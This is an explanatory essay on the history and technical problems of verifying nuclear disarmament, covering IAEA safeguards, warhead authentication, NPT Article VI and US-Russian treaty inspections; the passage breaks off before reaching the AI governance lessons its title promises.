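# Why no international body verifies nuclear disarmament, and what that suggests for AI governance

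## What verifying nuclear disarmament involves and who checks what today

Verifying nuclear disarmament means checking that a state has given up the nuclear weapons it claims to have given up. Inspectors have to find out whether the objects the state presents are real weapons, whether it dismantles them, and whether it secretly keeps or builds others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges all its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and almost every state belongs to it. Yet no international agency has a standing mandate to check that any state has destroyed a warhead.

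Verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations. *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, takes this definition from a UN expert panel. The judgement never amounts to proof, and how much information is enough depends on who has to be convinced. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a Vienna research centre's report, written partly by former treaty negotiators, calls the standard "sufficient confidence" and treats it as a political one that the parties settle among themselves.

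### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, also have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

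Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted from peaceful use to weapons. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards at home, but it bars them, like all other parties, from supplying nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover it. Article VI contains the disarmament duty, but no article appoints a body to verify compliance with it.

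Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. According to IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in May 2023, which give the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material under the state's control. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

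The five nuclear-weapon states instead have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each tells the IAEA which civil facilities it is willing to open, and the agency picks some of them. The IAEA says these agreements cover "some or all" of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The states made these offers partly for commercial reasons. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British nuclear regulator, traces them to worries that inspections would put the nuclear industries of non-nuclear-weapon states at a disadvantage against uninspected competitors.

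In practice, the IAEA checks few facilities under these offers. The website Hiroshima for Peace, drawing on the IAEA's annual report, lists ten across the five states for 2022. France had three (for making fuel, reprocessing and enrichment), the United Kingdom had an enrichment plant and two storage facilities, China had a power reactor and an enrichment plant, and Russia and the United States had one storage facility each. Worldwide, the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the IAEA has inspected twelve NRC-licensed facilities since 1980.

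The agency draws correspondingly narrow conclusions from these visits. In its statement for 2022, the IAEA (2023) reported on declared material in selected facilities in all five states and found no sign that any state had withdrawn material without declaring it. A state may withdraw material if it follows the agreement. A clean finding therefore means that the material a state chose to show stayed in place or was withdrawn under the agreement, and has no bearing on the state's weapons.

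### The arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the standard yearly estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft. The other 2,442 warheads were retired, according to the country table of SIPRI (2026): 1,342 American, 1,020 Russian and 80 French. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes retired warheads as "still relatively intact".

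The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. Kristensen and Korda think new production may soon outpace dismantlement. All these figures are estimates. FAS gives the same total as SIPRI but about 100 fewer deployed warheads. The best official source ended in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired without a successor.

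### Following one warhead

Verifying that the United States or Russia has scrapped a warhead would start with the warhead still on its missile. An inspector would check whether the number of warheads on the missile matches the owner's declaration. New START provided for these inspections. Without it, each government has only its own satellites and other intelligence, which negotiators call national technical means.

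The owner then takes the warhead off the missile and moves it to a store. An inspector would have to confirm that the object in the container is the warhead that came off the missile, and count the others in the store. Nobody checks this, and no US-Russian treaty has provided for it. Negotiators left it out deliberately because, as Mayhew and colleagues explain, past treaties were meant to keep either side from launching a disarming first strike, and a stored warhead cannot be used in one. They instead counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads indirectly, through counting rules. Missiles are also far easier to watch from above than warheads.

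After the military retires a warhead, it waits to be dismantled. In the United States, the Department of Energy has custody of it while it waits, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). Dismantling a warhead means separating the conventional high explosive from the "pit", the core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An inspector would need to confirm that a real warhead entered the building, that its explosive and nuclear material came out separately, and that nothing was secretly removed. No outside body does this in any of the nine nuclear-armed states. SIPRI's estimates of retired American and Russian warheads fell by 265 between January 2025 and January 2026, but no international inspector confirmed that any of those warheads had been dismantled.

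The metal remains, and a state could put it into a new weapon. An inspector would have to establish how much there is, that it came from weapons, and that the owner has converted it into a form that is expensive and slow to convert back. (No disarmament is strictly irreversible, since a state that knows how to make weapons can start again.) This last step has the best record of outside checking. Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, which began in 1993, Russia diluted weapon-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations, and US monitors followed the process with measurements, documents and continuous monitoring equipment. This was a bilateral arrangement in which the buyer checked the seller. A US-Russian agreement of 2000 on 34 tonnes of plutonium included a role for the IAEA, but it left the detailed procedures for later and ran into disputes over cost and method. Today a nuclear-weapon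 state could add surplus weapon material to what it offers the IAEA for inspection, but it is not obliged to.

### Three problems that need different answers

Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead, because a state could present a convincing dummy and keep the real thing. Most proposals rely on radiation, since plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. One method checks attributes, and the object passes if its measured values fall within agreed ranges. The ranges must be wide enough to hide design details, but the wider they are, the easier it is to pass off other radioactive material as a warhead. A second method compares the object with a template, a set of measurements from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and reports only whether the two match. Inspectors then need a reason to trust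 the original warhead, such as having picked it at random from the declared stockpile. Materials around the fissile core complicate both methods, because they distort the radiation in ways that can hide a fake or reveal the warhead's inner structure. Mayhew and colleagues call such systems "somewhat mature", but add that no treaty has yet used one.

If the object passes, the inspector still has to know that the same object reaches the dismantlement bench, perhaps months later and several hundred kilometres away. A chain of custody uses seals, tags and surveillance to show whether anyone has swapped or opened an item between two checks. For example, the inspector closes a container with a seal that has a unique pattern of scratches, then photographs the seal. At the next site she compares the seal with the photograph. If the pattern differs or the seal is broken, she can no longer rely on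 the earlier measurement. The IAEA routinely uses these methods with civil nuclear material.

Some proposals would track warheads in this way without checking that they are genuine. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States developed one such proposal, the "Warhead Passport". States would declare where their warheads are, and sensors would show that no declared item leaves the monitored sites. Nuclear-weapon states might accept this more readily because nobody would measure the warheads. But the system would rely on the owner's word that the items are warheads.

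Radiation measurements and seals do not help inspectors find warheads that the state never declared. Verifiers distinguish between a declaration's correctness (each item is as described) and its completeness (no items are missing). An inspector could confirm every item on a list of 500 warheads while another 50 lay in a tunnel. To look for undeclared warheads, inspectors need production records, access to places where the state says there is nothing, and people willing to talk. The IAEA had that kind of access in South Africa in the 1990s, at the government's invitation.

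Completeness also matters more as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues compare the effect of a 10 per cent error on large and small arsenals. With 4,000 warheads, it leaves 400 unaccounted for, which changes little between two states that can destroy each other anyway. With 100, it leaves only ten, but those ten affect the military balance far more. If arsenals were cut to zero, one or two hidden warheads could decide a conflict. An inspection system that both sides find adequate today would therefore have to become more intrusive with each round of cuts. Laboratories have at least candidate solutions to the problems of authenticity and custody, but completeness depends on how much of its territory and past a state will open to inspection, which no instrument can settle.

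### What inspectors may not learn

Inspectors could easily confirm that a warhead is authentic if they were free to open and measure it, but every nuclear-armed state guards its designs from rivals, and the NPT adds a legal barrier when the inspector comes from a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to assist such a state "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids that state to seek or receive assistance in making them. An inspector who learned the mass and shape of a plutonium core would know part of a weapon design, and both governments could be in breach. An international agency would face this legal problem because it recruits from everywhere, whereas American and Russian inspectors examining each other's weapons do not, since both come from nuclear-weapon states.

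The articles prohibit help towards a weapon but do not forbid inspection. Heireng and Enger conclude that non-nuclear-weapon states can take a real part in verification so long as the host protects sensitive information, and they name two ways to protect it, information barriers and managed access. An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result. It could be a closed box with a radiation detector inside and two lamps outside. The box checks whether the object contains more than an agreed amount of weapon-grade plutonium and lights the green or red lamp, while the readings that a physicist could use to reconstruct the design stay inside. Managed access is a set of rules for letting inspectors into a sensitive site while shielding what they may not see. The host might hang sheets over the machine tools, lead the inspectors along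 a marked path and let them hold a detector two metres from a container that they may not open.

But both sides have to trust the box. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the green lamp, while the host fears that the inspector has hidden a recorder inside and will insist on certifying any device that comes near a warhead. Physicists have worked for about a decade on "zero-knowledge" methods, which would show that an object is a warhead without revealing anything else about it, but these are complex and unfamiliar to the officials who would have to agree to them.

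Leaving verification to the nuclear-weapon states would avoid much of this trouble. But at a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from non-nuclear-weapon states objected that their countries would then have to trust the nuclear-weapon states to comply, even though their countries had given up nuclear weapons relying on those states' commitments.

### Who holds which function

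The table sets out the present division of labour.

| What needs checking | Who checks it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states | IAEA | Compulsory under NPT Article III; covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Civil nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states | IAEA | Voluntary; covers facilities that the state offers and the agency selects |
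| Listed facilities and material in India, Pakistan and Israel | IAEA | Separate agreements; cover only the listed items |
| Nuclear test explosions | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | Monitoring stations operate; on-site inspections must wait until the 1996 treaty enters into force |
| Numbers of deployed US and Russian strategic weapons | Each of the two states, by its own intelligence | No treaty since February 2026 |
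| Dismantlement of warheads and elimination of arsenals | | |

No international body has a worldwide mandate to verify nuclear disarmament, but the Pelindaba Treaty, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, authorises the IAEA to verify the dismantlement of any nuclear explosives there. The US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative traces the clause to the agency's work in South Africa. No African state has nuclear weapons today. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons provides for an authority to verify the elimination of nuclear weapons anywhere, but its parties have not yet designated one.

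## How Article VI came to have no verification agency

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an International Disarmament Organization (IDO) that would verify disarmament in every country, including their own. The IDO was part of a larger plan for "general and complete disarmament", under which states would keep only the forces they needed for order at home and would supply troops to the United Nations. The plan was never adopted. When the same two governments drafted the NPT a few years later, the treaty ended up with a duty to negotiate on disarmament but no agency to verify it.

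### The International Disarmament Organization

John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, negotiated in Washington, Moscow and New York through the summer of 1961. *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) sets out the eight principles they settled on. The sixth put all disarmament measures, from beginning to end, under "strict and effective international control" by an International Disarmament Organization (IDO). The IDO would operate within the framework of the United Nations and include every party to the agreement. Its inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary" for verification. Under the fourth principle, states would move to the next stage of disarmament only after a decision that all measures in the previous stage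 had been carried out and verified.

Both governments then turned the principles into treaty language for a new negotiating forum in Geneva, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The committee's co-chairmen, Zorin and Dean (1962), sent the Soviet draft of March 1962 to New York in their *Report to the United Nations Disarmament Commission*. The draft gave the IDO a conference of all parties, a smaller control council and its own staff in every member country. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats on the control council but no veto there, because the control council would decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. However, the IDO could only report a violation, and enforcement would have stayed with the Security Council, where each of the five has a veto.

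The American outline of April 1962 had a similar structure but described the inspectors' work in more detail. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), the first stage would have cut each main type of weapon by 30 per cent in three yearly steps. In each step, the parties would bring a tenth of their listed missiles, aircraft, tanks and ships to depots under the supervision of the International Disarmament Organization (IDO), then destroy them or convert them to peaceful use.

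The outline suggested inspection by zones to find weapons that a state might be hiding. Each party would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each zone held, but not where they were. Other parties would choose a zone, the host would reveal the exact locations in it, and inspectors would search it from the air and on the ground. That zone would stay open to inspection while inspectors moved on to others, and by the end of the third stage they would have covered the whole country. Each state would thus reveal its secrets at roughly the pace that all parties disarmed, and a state that cheated could not know which zone would be inspected next.

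The outline gave much less detail on warheads. In the first stage, the parties would stop making fissile material for weapons, and the two great powers would transfer agreed amounts of weapon-grade uranium to other uses under IDO inspection. In the second stage, they would begin to destroy the non-nuclear parts of their weapons, and at the end of it they would register their remaining warheads. But the outline listed the means of eliminating the stockpiles among the "unresolved questions" for the parties to examine later, so the IDO would have received its mandate before anyone had worked out how it could check that a warhead had been eliminated.

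### Why the plan lapsed

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on what inspectors should check. The Americans wanted them to check the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed. *Freedom From War*, the US disarmament programme of September 1961, required the control organization to certify that retained forces stayed within the limits. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1961) and its notes record that Zorin accepted all but one sentence of the American draft of the principles. The missing sentence, which McCloy put on record in a letter to Zorin, concerned retained forces. Soviet negotiators had raised the objection from the start. In June, according to the US State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, they feared that Washington wanted isolated measures involving "control over armaments", by which they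 meant inspection without disarmament.

Two Soviet diplomats, Kokeyev and Androsov, later attributed this fear to the military balance in *Verification* (1990). In the 1950s the United States had many more nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders thought that anyone who learned where their strategic sites were could help the Americans target them. They had rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal, which would have allowed each country to fly over the other's territory, for the same reason. Moscow therefore wanted disarmament first and offered inspectors free access once it was complete. Washington suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat and wanted a working control body before it cut anything.

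Kokeyev and Androsov write as representatives of one side, and they accuse Western governments of using verification as a pretext to drag out talks. But they concede that some of the Western insistence was sincere, and that their own government held on to its objections in the 1970s, after parity had removed the old reason for them. These admissions suggest that the IDO's failure was not purely technical. Each side could describe an inspection system it would accept, but only if the steps came in an order the other side thought dangerous.

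By June 1962, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament had held 46 plenary meetings and accepted only a working draft of the preamble, which contained alternative wordings and still needed governments' approval. The Soviet and American co-chairmen then produced the *Working draft of Article 4 of Part II of the treaty*, Part II being the section on the first stage. The two countries also disagreed on the cuts. The Soviet draft would have eliminated all missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, while the Americans offered a 30 per cent cut. In the committee's records, a Romanian delegate objected that equal percentage cuts would preserve and even increase any lead one side already had.

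By the start of 1964, as a delegate reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was calling for limits on the arms race "step by step". Such partial agreements did not need a universal inspectorate. Kokeyev and Androsov observe that in this period the powers agreed on verification only where nobody expected to use it soon, as on the moon; where it did not cover the nuclear powers' own activities, as in the NPT; or where each side could rely on its own satellites, as in the US-Soviet strategic arms agreements of the 1970s.

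No government ever formally abandoned the International Disarmament Organization (IDO). It was to be created with a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but no such treaty was concluded. The idea remained under discussion for a while. A study by the Washington Center of Foreign Policy Research (1968), from the month before the NPT opened for signature, devotes a whole part to designs for an international arms control organization. Ten years later, the United Nations still listed the question of establishing an IDO among the topics for a special session of the General Assembly.

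### From specific steps to a duty to negotiate

The NPT began as a much narrower proposal. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on and other states would promise not to acquire them. Four years later, in resolution 2028, it called for a treaty with an acceptable balance of obligations between the two groups. Serious drafting did not begin until late 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute over plans for a shared NATO nuclear force.

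Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted something in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. According to *NPT@50*, an account from the Indian defence institute IDSA, India, whose neighbour China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, asked for cuts in existing arsenals leading to their elimination, protection for states without nuclear weapons, and safeguards that would not hold back peaceful nuclear energy. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) describes "package deals", proposed by both India and Sweden, that would have tied the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons to agreement on specific steps: a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and reductions in the American and Soviet arsenals.

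The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that no treaty was possible on such terms. Harries finds that the other delegations understood this, whether they liked it or not. The two superpowers could also rely on most non-nuclear-weapon states fearing new nuclear powers in their own regions more than they resented the old ones. The superpowers' first identical drafts, which Shaker (2016, the online edition of a standard history from 1980) dates to 24 August 1967, contained no article on disarmament.

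In September, Mexico proposed an article on disarmament negotiations. Burr, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the proposal to concern that the treaty would give most of the world "second class status". Mexico's text required only the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate, and it named the subjects, including nuclear tests, the manufacture of weapons and existing stockpiles. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called this an "imperfect obligation" and did not claim that it would force anyone to disarm. He told the committee that demanding specific measures in the near future would amount to opposing the treaty itself.

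The superpowers took up the idea in their drafts of 18 January 1968, but dropped Mexico's list and extended the duty to all parties. Sweden, which had pressed harder for specific steps than any country except India, then gave way. Its chief negotiator, Alva Myrdal, accepted that states could hardly bind themselves legally "to arrive at agreements". Sweden settled for tighter wording, with amendments that added the phrase "at an early date" and made clear that the disarmament in question was nuclear. The joint draft of 11 March 1968 included these changes, but India refused to sign the treaty.

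This sequence explains much of why Article VI has no inspectors. In Harries's account, the delegations argued over which disarmament steps to require, not over who would check them. A ban on producing fissile material would have required inspections of American and Soviet plants, so by refusing the specific steps the superpowers also avoided inspections. Only a promise to negotiate remained, which gave inspectors nothing to measure. Verification would have to come with whatever agreements the negotiations produced. The promise not to acquire weapons, by contrast, applied to material and plants that already existed, and the treaty set deadlines for non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

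### What the words require

Each party to the NPT undertakes in Article VI "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on effective measures of nuclear disarmament, and on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective ...".

Article VI ends with the words "under strict and effective international control", which come from the plans of 1961, and lawyers disagree about what they apply to. On the narrow reading, they describe only the treaty on general and complete disarmament, which a comma and a second "on" separate from the nuclear measures. Two nuclear-armed states could then agree to scrap warheads and still comply with Article VI, whether or not they checked each other. On the broad reading, nuclear disarmament needs international control as well. Supporters of this reading can point to the McCloy-Zorin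 principles, which applied the same words to every disarmament measure and expressly included the elimination of nuclear stockpiles.

Both grammar and practice support the narrow reading. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits from 1972 onwards without any international inspectorate, and few governments called this a breach. Even on the narrow reading, a treaty on general and complete disarmament would have to place nuclear weapons under international control. The disagreement is about whether agreements that states might make before such a treaty must do so too.

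The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, read Article VI broadly in July 1996. The General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split on that question, but they unanimously added that there is an obligation to pursue in good faith, and to bring to a conclusion, negotiations leading to "nuclear disarmament in all its aspects under strict and effective international control".

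The paragraph departs from the text of Article VI in two ways. It turns a duty to negotiate into a duty to finish negotiating, and it applies the words on control to nuclear disarmament rather than general disarmament. The judges defended the first change by arguing that Article VI aims at a precise result, so negotiating alone would not be enough. They gave no separate reasons for the second. Roland Timerbaev, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the Soviet Union, nevertheless cited the paragraph before the 2000 review conference as a reaffirmation of what the nuclear-weapon states had already promised.

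Christopher Ford, then a US official, set out the opposing case in 2007. He argued that the parties owe one another only an honest attempt to negotiate, and that the Court's opinion was non-binding and went beyond the question put to the Court. He relied on the drafting history. Harries, who is more sympathetic to the non-nuclear-weapon states, agrees with him that delegations tried and failed to link the treaty to specific disarmament measures. This history is evidence against the Court's view that the parties must conclude negotiations, because Sweden had given up that demand. It is weaker evidence about international control, which the delegations seem hardly to have argued over.

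Even under the Court's reading, Article VI does not create an agency. "International control" could mean a new organization, the IAEA, or inspectors from several treaty parties working together, and the judges did not choose among them. A government that accepted the whole opinion would still have to negotiate the creation of a verification agency.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to get a binding judgment. In April 2014 it filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate in good faith. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those three had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and the other six did not agree to be sued. Because India and Pakistan are outside the NPT, the Marshall Islands had to argue in their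 cases that the duty to negotiate had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without ruling on this argument. The majority held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed its applications, because it had not made its complaint clear enough for the three governments to know that it opposed their conduct. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, which the president's casting vote decided, and voted nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. The judgments added nothing to the advisory opinion's interpretation of Article VI, and no court has yet decided whether any state has broken the duty to negotiate.

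### The review conferences

The NPT's parties meet every five years at a review conference to judge progress. During the treaty negotiations, British officials planned to sell the conference to the West Germans as a way for non-nuclear-weapon states to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear-weapon states. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make lack of progress an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. Harries concludes that dissatisfied states have had little leverage at the conferences except to block a final document. The nuclear-weapon states can also block one, because the conferences work by consensus.

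The conferences also have no inspectors' findings on disarmament to work from. Each government reports on itself, and the others respond. Most participants at the second conference, in 1980, held that the nuclear-weapon states had not done enough under Article VI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. The Acronym Institute reported that Britain told the 1995 conference it was "fully committed" to practical disarmament measures, including good-faith negotiations.

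Three conferences agreed on texts that bear on verification. In 1995 the parties made the NPT permanent, after an initial term of 25 years, and adopted a set of principles. These called for a test ban with effective international verification, and for IAEA safeguards on fissile material that states moved from military to peaceful use. The passage on eliminating nuclear weapons kept the sentence structure of Article VI, again placing "strict and effective international control" next to general and complete disarmament.

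The 2000 conference went further with thirteen "practical steps". One was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. Another asked those states to place fissile material they no longer needed for military purposes under verification by the IAEA or another international body. The thirteenth called for further development of the verification capabilities that nuclear disarmament agreements would require, but it did not assign the work to anyone.

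At the 2010 review conference, the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, committing to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. They also encouraged all states to support legally binding verification arrangements, in the context of the IAEA, for the fissile material that each nuclear-weapon state had declared surplus. No review conference has come closer to giving an international agency a disarmament role. But the plan did not require states to support these arrangements, which would have covered material and not warheads and would have let each nuclear-weapon state decide what was surplus.

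Such principles have done little to restrain the five. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental organizations, accuses France of violating the principle of irreversibility by announcing an increase in its arsenal. It also notes that the five are not negotiating disarmament with one another and that New START has expired without a replacement. France can answer that a principle in a conference document is a political commitment, not a treaty limit, and no body has the authority to settle the point.

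### Three conferences without a result

The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 adopted no substantive final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page final draft to the delegates because he saw that they would not agree. One paragraph of the draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Anonymous diplomats said the US delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this and protested that the drafters had cut an earlier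 passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

The participants disagree about who was to blame. Viet said that no single state had blocked consensus. He called the paragraph on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure, but mentioned difficulties in more than one section. The US delegation accused Iran of "shirking accountability" for violating the treaty, and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimize unlawful attacks, according to AP. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association blamed the major powers in general for inaction and intransigence. Rebecca Johnson, a British disarmament campaigner, singled out the United States and Russia for ignoring their disarmament commitments.

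Analysts are similarly divided. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and wants future conferences to focus on other issues. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds divisions across disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Goodman's account fits the last days of the conference well, but Viet's remark about several sections suggests that a text without the paragraph on Iran might have failed too. If adopted, the draft, which AP called "watered-down", would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to little.

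The only inspections central to the dispute were those of Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state. Iran had not let the IAEA into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, and the Western group wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement. The conference did not adopt the 2026 text, including any provisions in the drafts on verifying disarmament, so the 2010 action plan is still the last statement on the subject that all the parties have accepted.

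## US-Russian inspections under the INF, START and New START treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed on nuclear cuts between themselves and used their own inspectors to check them, with no international agency taking part. Each country's inspectors visited the other's missile bases from 1988 until March 2020, apart from a gap after December 2009.

### The earlier agreements

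The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Inspectors checked the missiles at each base against lists the governments had exchanged, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and came back at short notice to look for any that remained. For 13 years each side could also keep inspectors at the gate of one missile factory in the other country, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

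The INF Treaty did not require either country to destroy its warheads. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on warheads. A missile rated at ten warheads counted as ten even if it carried only six. The treaty expired in December 2009.

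Under the 1993 uranium purchase agreement, the basis of the Megatons to Megawatts programme, Russia was to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into fuel for American reactors over twenty years. The often-quoted figure of 20,000 warheads assumes 25 kilograms of this uranium per weapon. At the Russian plants, American monitors used portable detectors to check that containers held highly enriched uranium, and instruments on the pipes measured enrichment and flow during dilution. Russian monitors visited American plants to confirm that the fuel went to peaceful use.

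The Americans saw the uranium only after Russia had dismantled the weapons. They could confirm that it was weapon-grade, but they had to take Russia's word that it came from warheads. Russia also earned money on every shipment, an incentive that arms control treaties do not provide. Deliveries and monitoring both ended in 2013.

### New START's limits

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Each country had seven years to meet three limits. Both met them by the 5 February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The two governments published the following figures that month, as reported by the Arms Control Association.

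| | Limit | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and counted for deployed bombers | 1,550 | 1,444 | 1,350 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 527 | 652 |
| Deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers | 800 | 779 | 800 |

A missile is deployed when it sits in an operational launcher. The third limit also covers empty launchers, because a country with hundreds of them in reserve could load them and quickly exceed the other two limits. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, gives this explanation and describes the inspection rules in detail.

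New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, rather than the number START I assigned to it. Each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere, counts as one warhead, even if it holds a conventional explosive. Each bomber also counts as one warhead, although it can carry many more. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors counting real loads would find zero.

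### Data, notifications and satellites

Verification began with each government's own declaration. Twice a year, each side gave the other its totals and the number of warheads on deployed missiles at each missile and submarine base. Between these updates, the two sides sent notifications through a permanent communications link, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A side that took a missile out of its silo for maintenance had five days to report the change. Each side also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which gave the other time to point a satellite at the gate.

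Each side promised not to blind or jam the other's satellites or hide its forces from them, though it could keep its usual shelters and covers at missile bases. The treaty also needed inspectors because satellites can find silos, submarines and bombers but cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight, "Type Two", covered sites that held only non-deployed systems, such as storage and repair sites, or confirmed that a launcher or missile had been eliminated. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a Type One inspection covered what had previously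 taken two, because the team checked both the base's data and a missile's warheads.

By February 2018 the United States and Russia had carried out 252 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications. That equals the full quota of 36 inspections a year for seven years, so each side had used all of its inspections, including after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By early 2020 the totals had reached 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications, according to State Department figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

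Disputes under New START went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments met at least twice a year unless they agreed otherwise. Either government could raise a complaint, for example about a new kind of weapon, but the commission had no independent members and could not impose a ruling. In 2018 Russia met its own limits but objected to the way the United States had converted some submarine launchers and B-52H bombers, and no outside body could decide whether the objection was justified.

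### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an American team wants to inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos. Washington announces the team's arrival at least 32 hours ahead, without naming the base. The team has no more than ten members, all American citizens on a list that Russia has already seen. It lands at one of two agreed airports, and within four hours its leader names the base in writing. Starting one hour later, crews at the base may not open silo doors, remove missiles or start work on the warheads.

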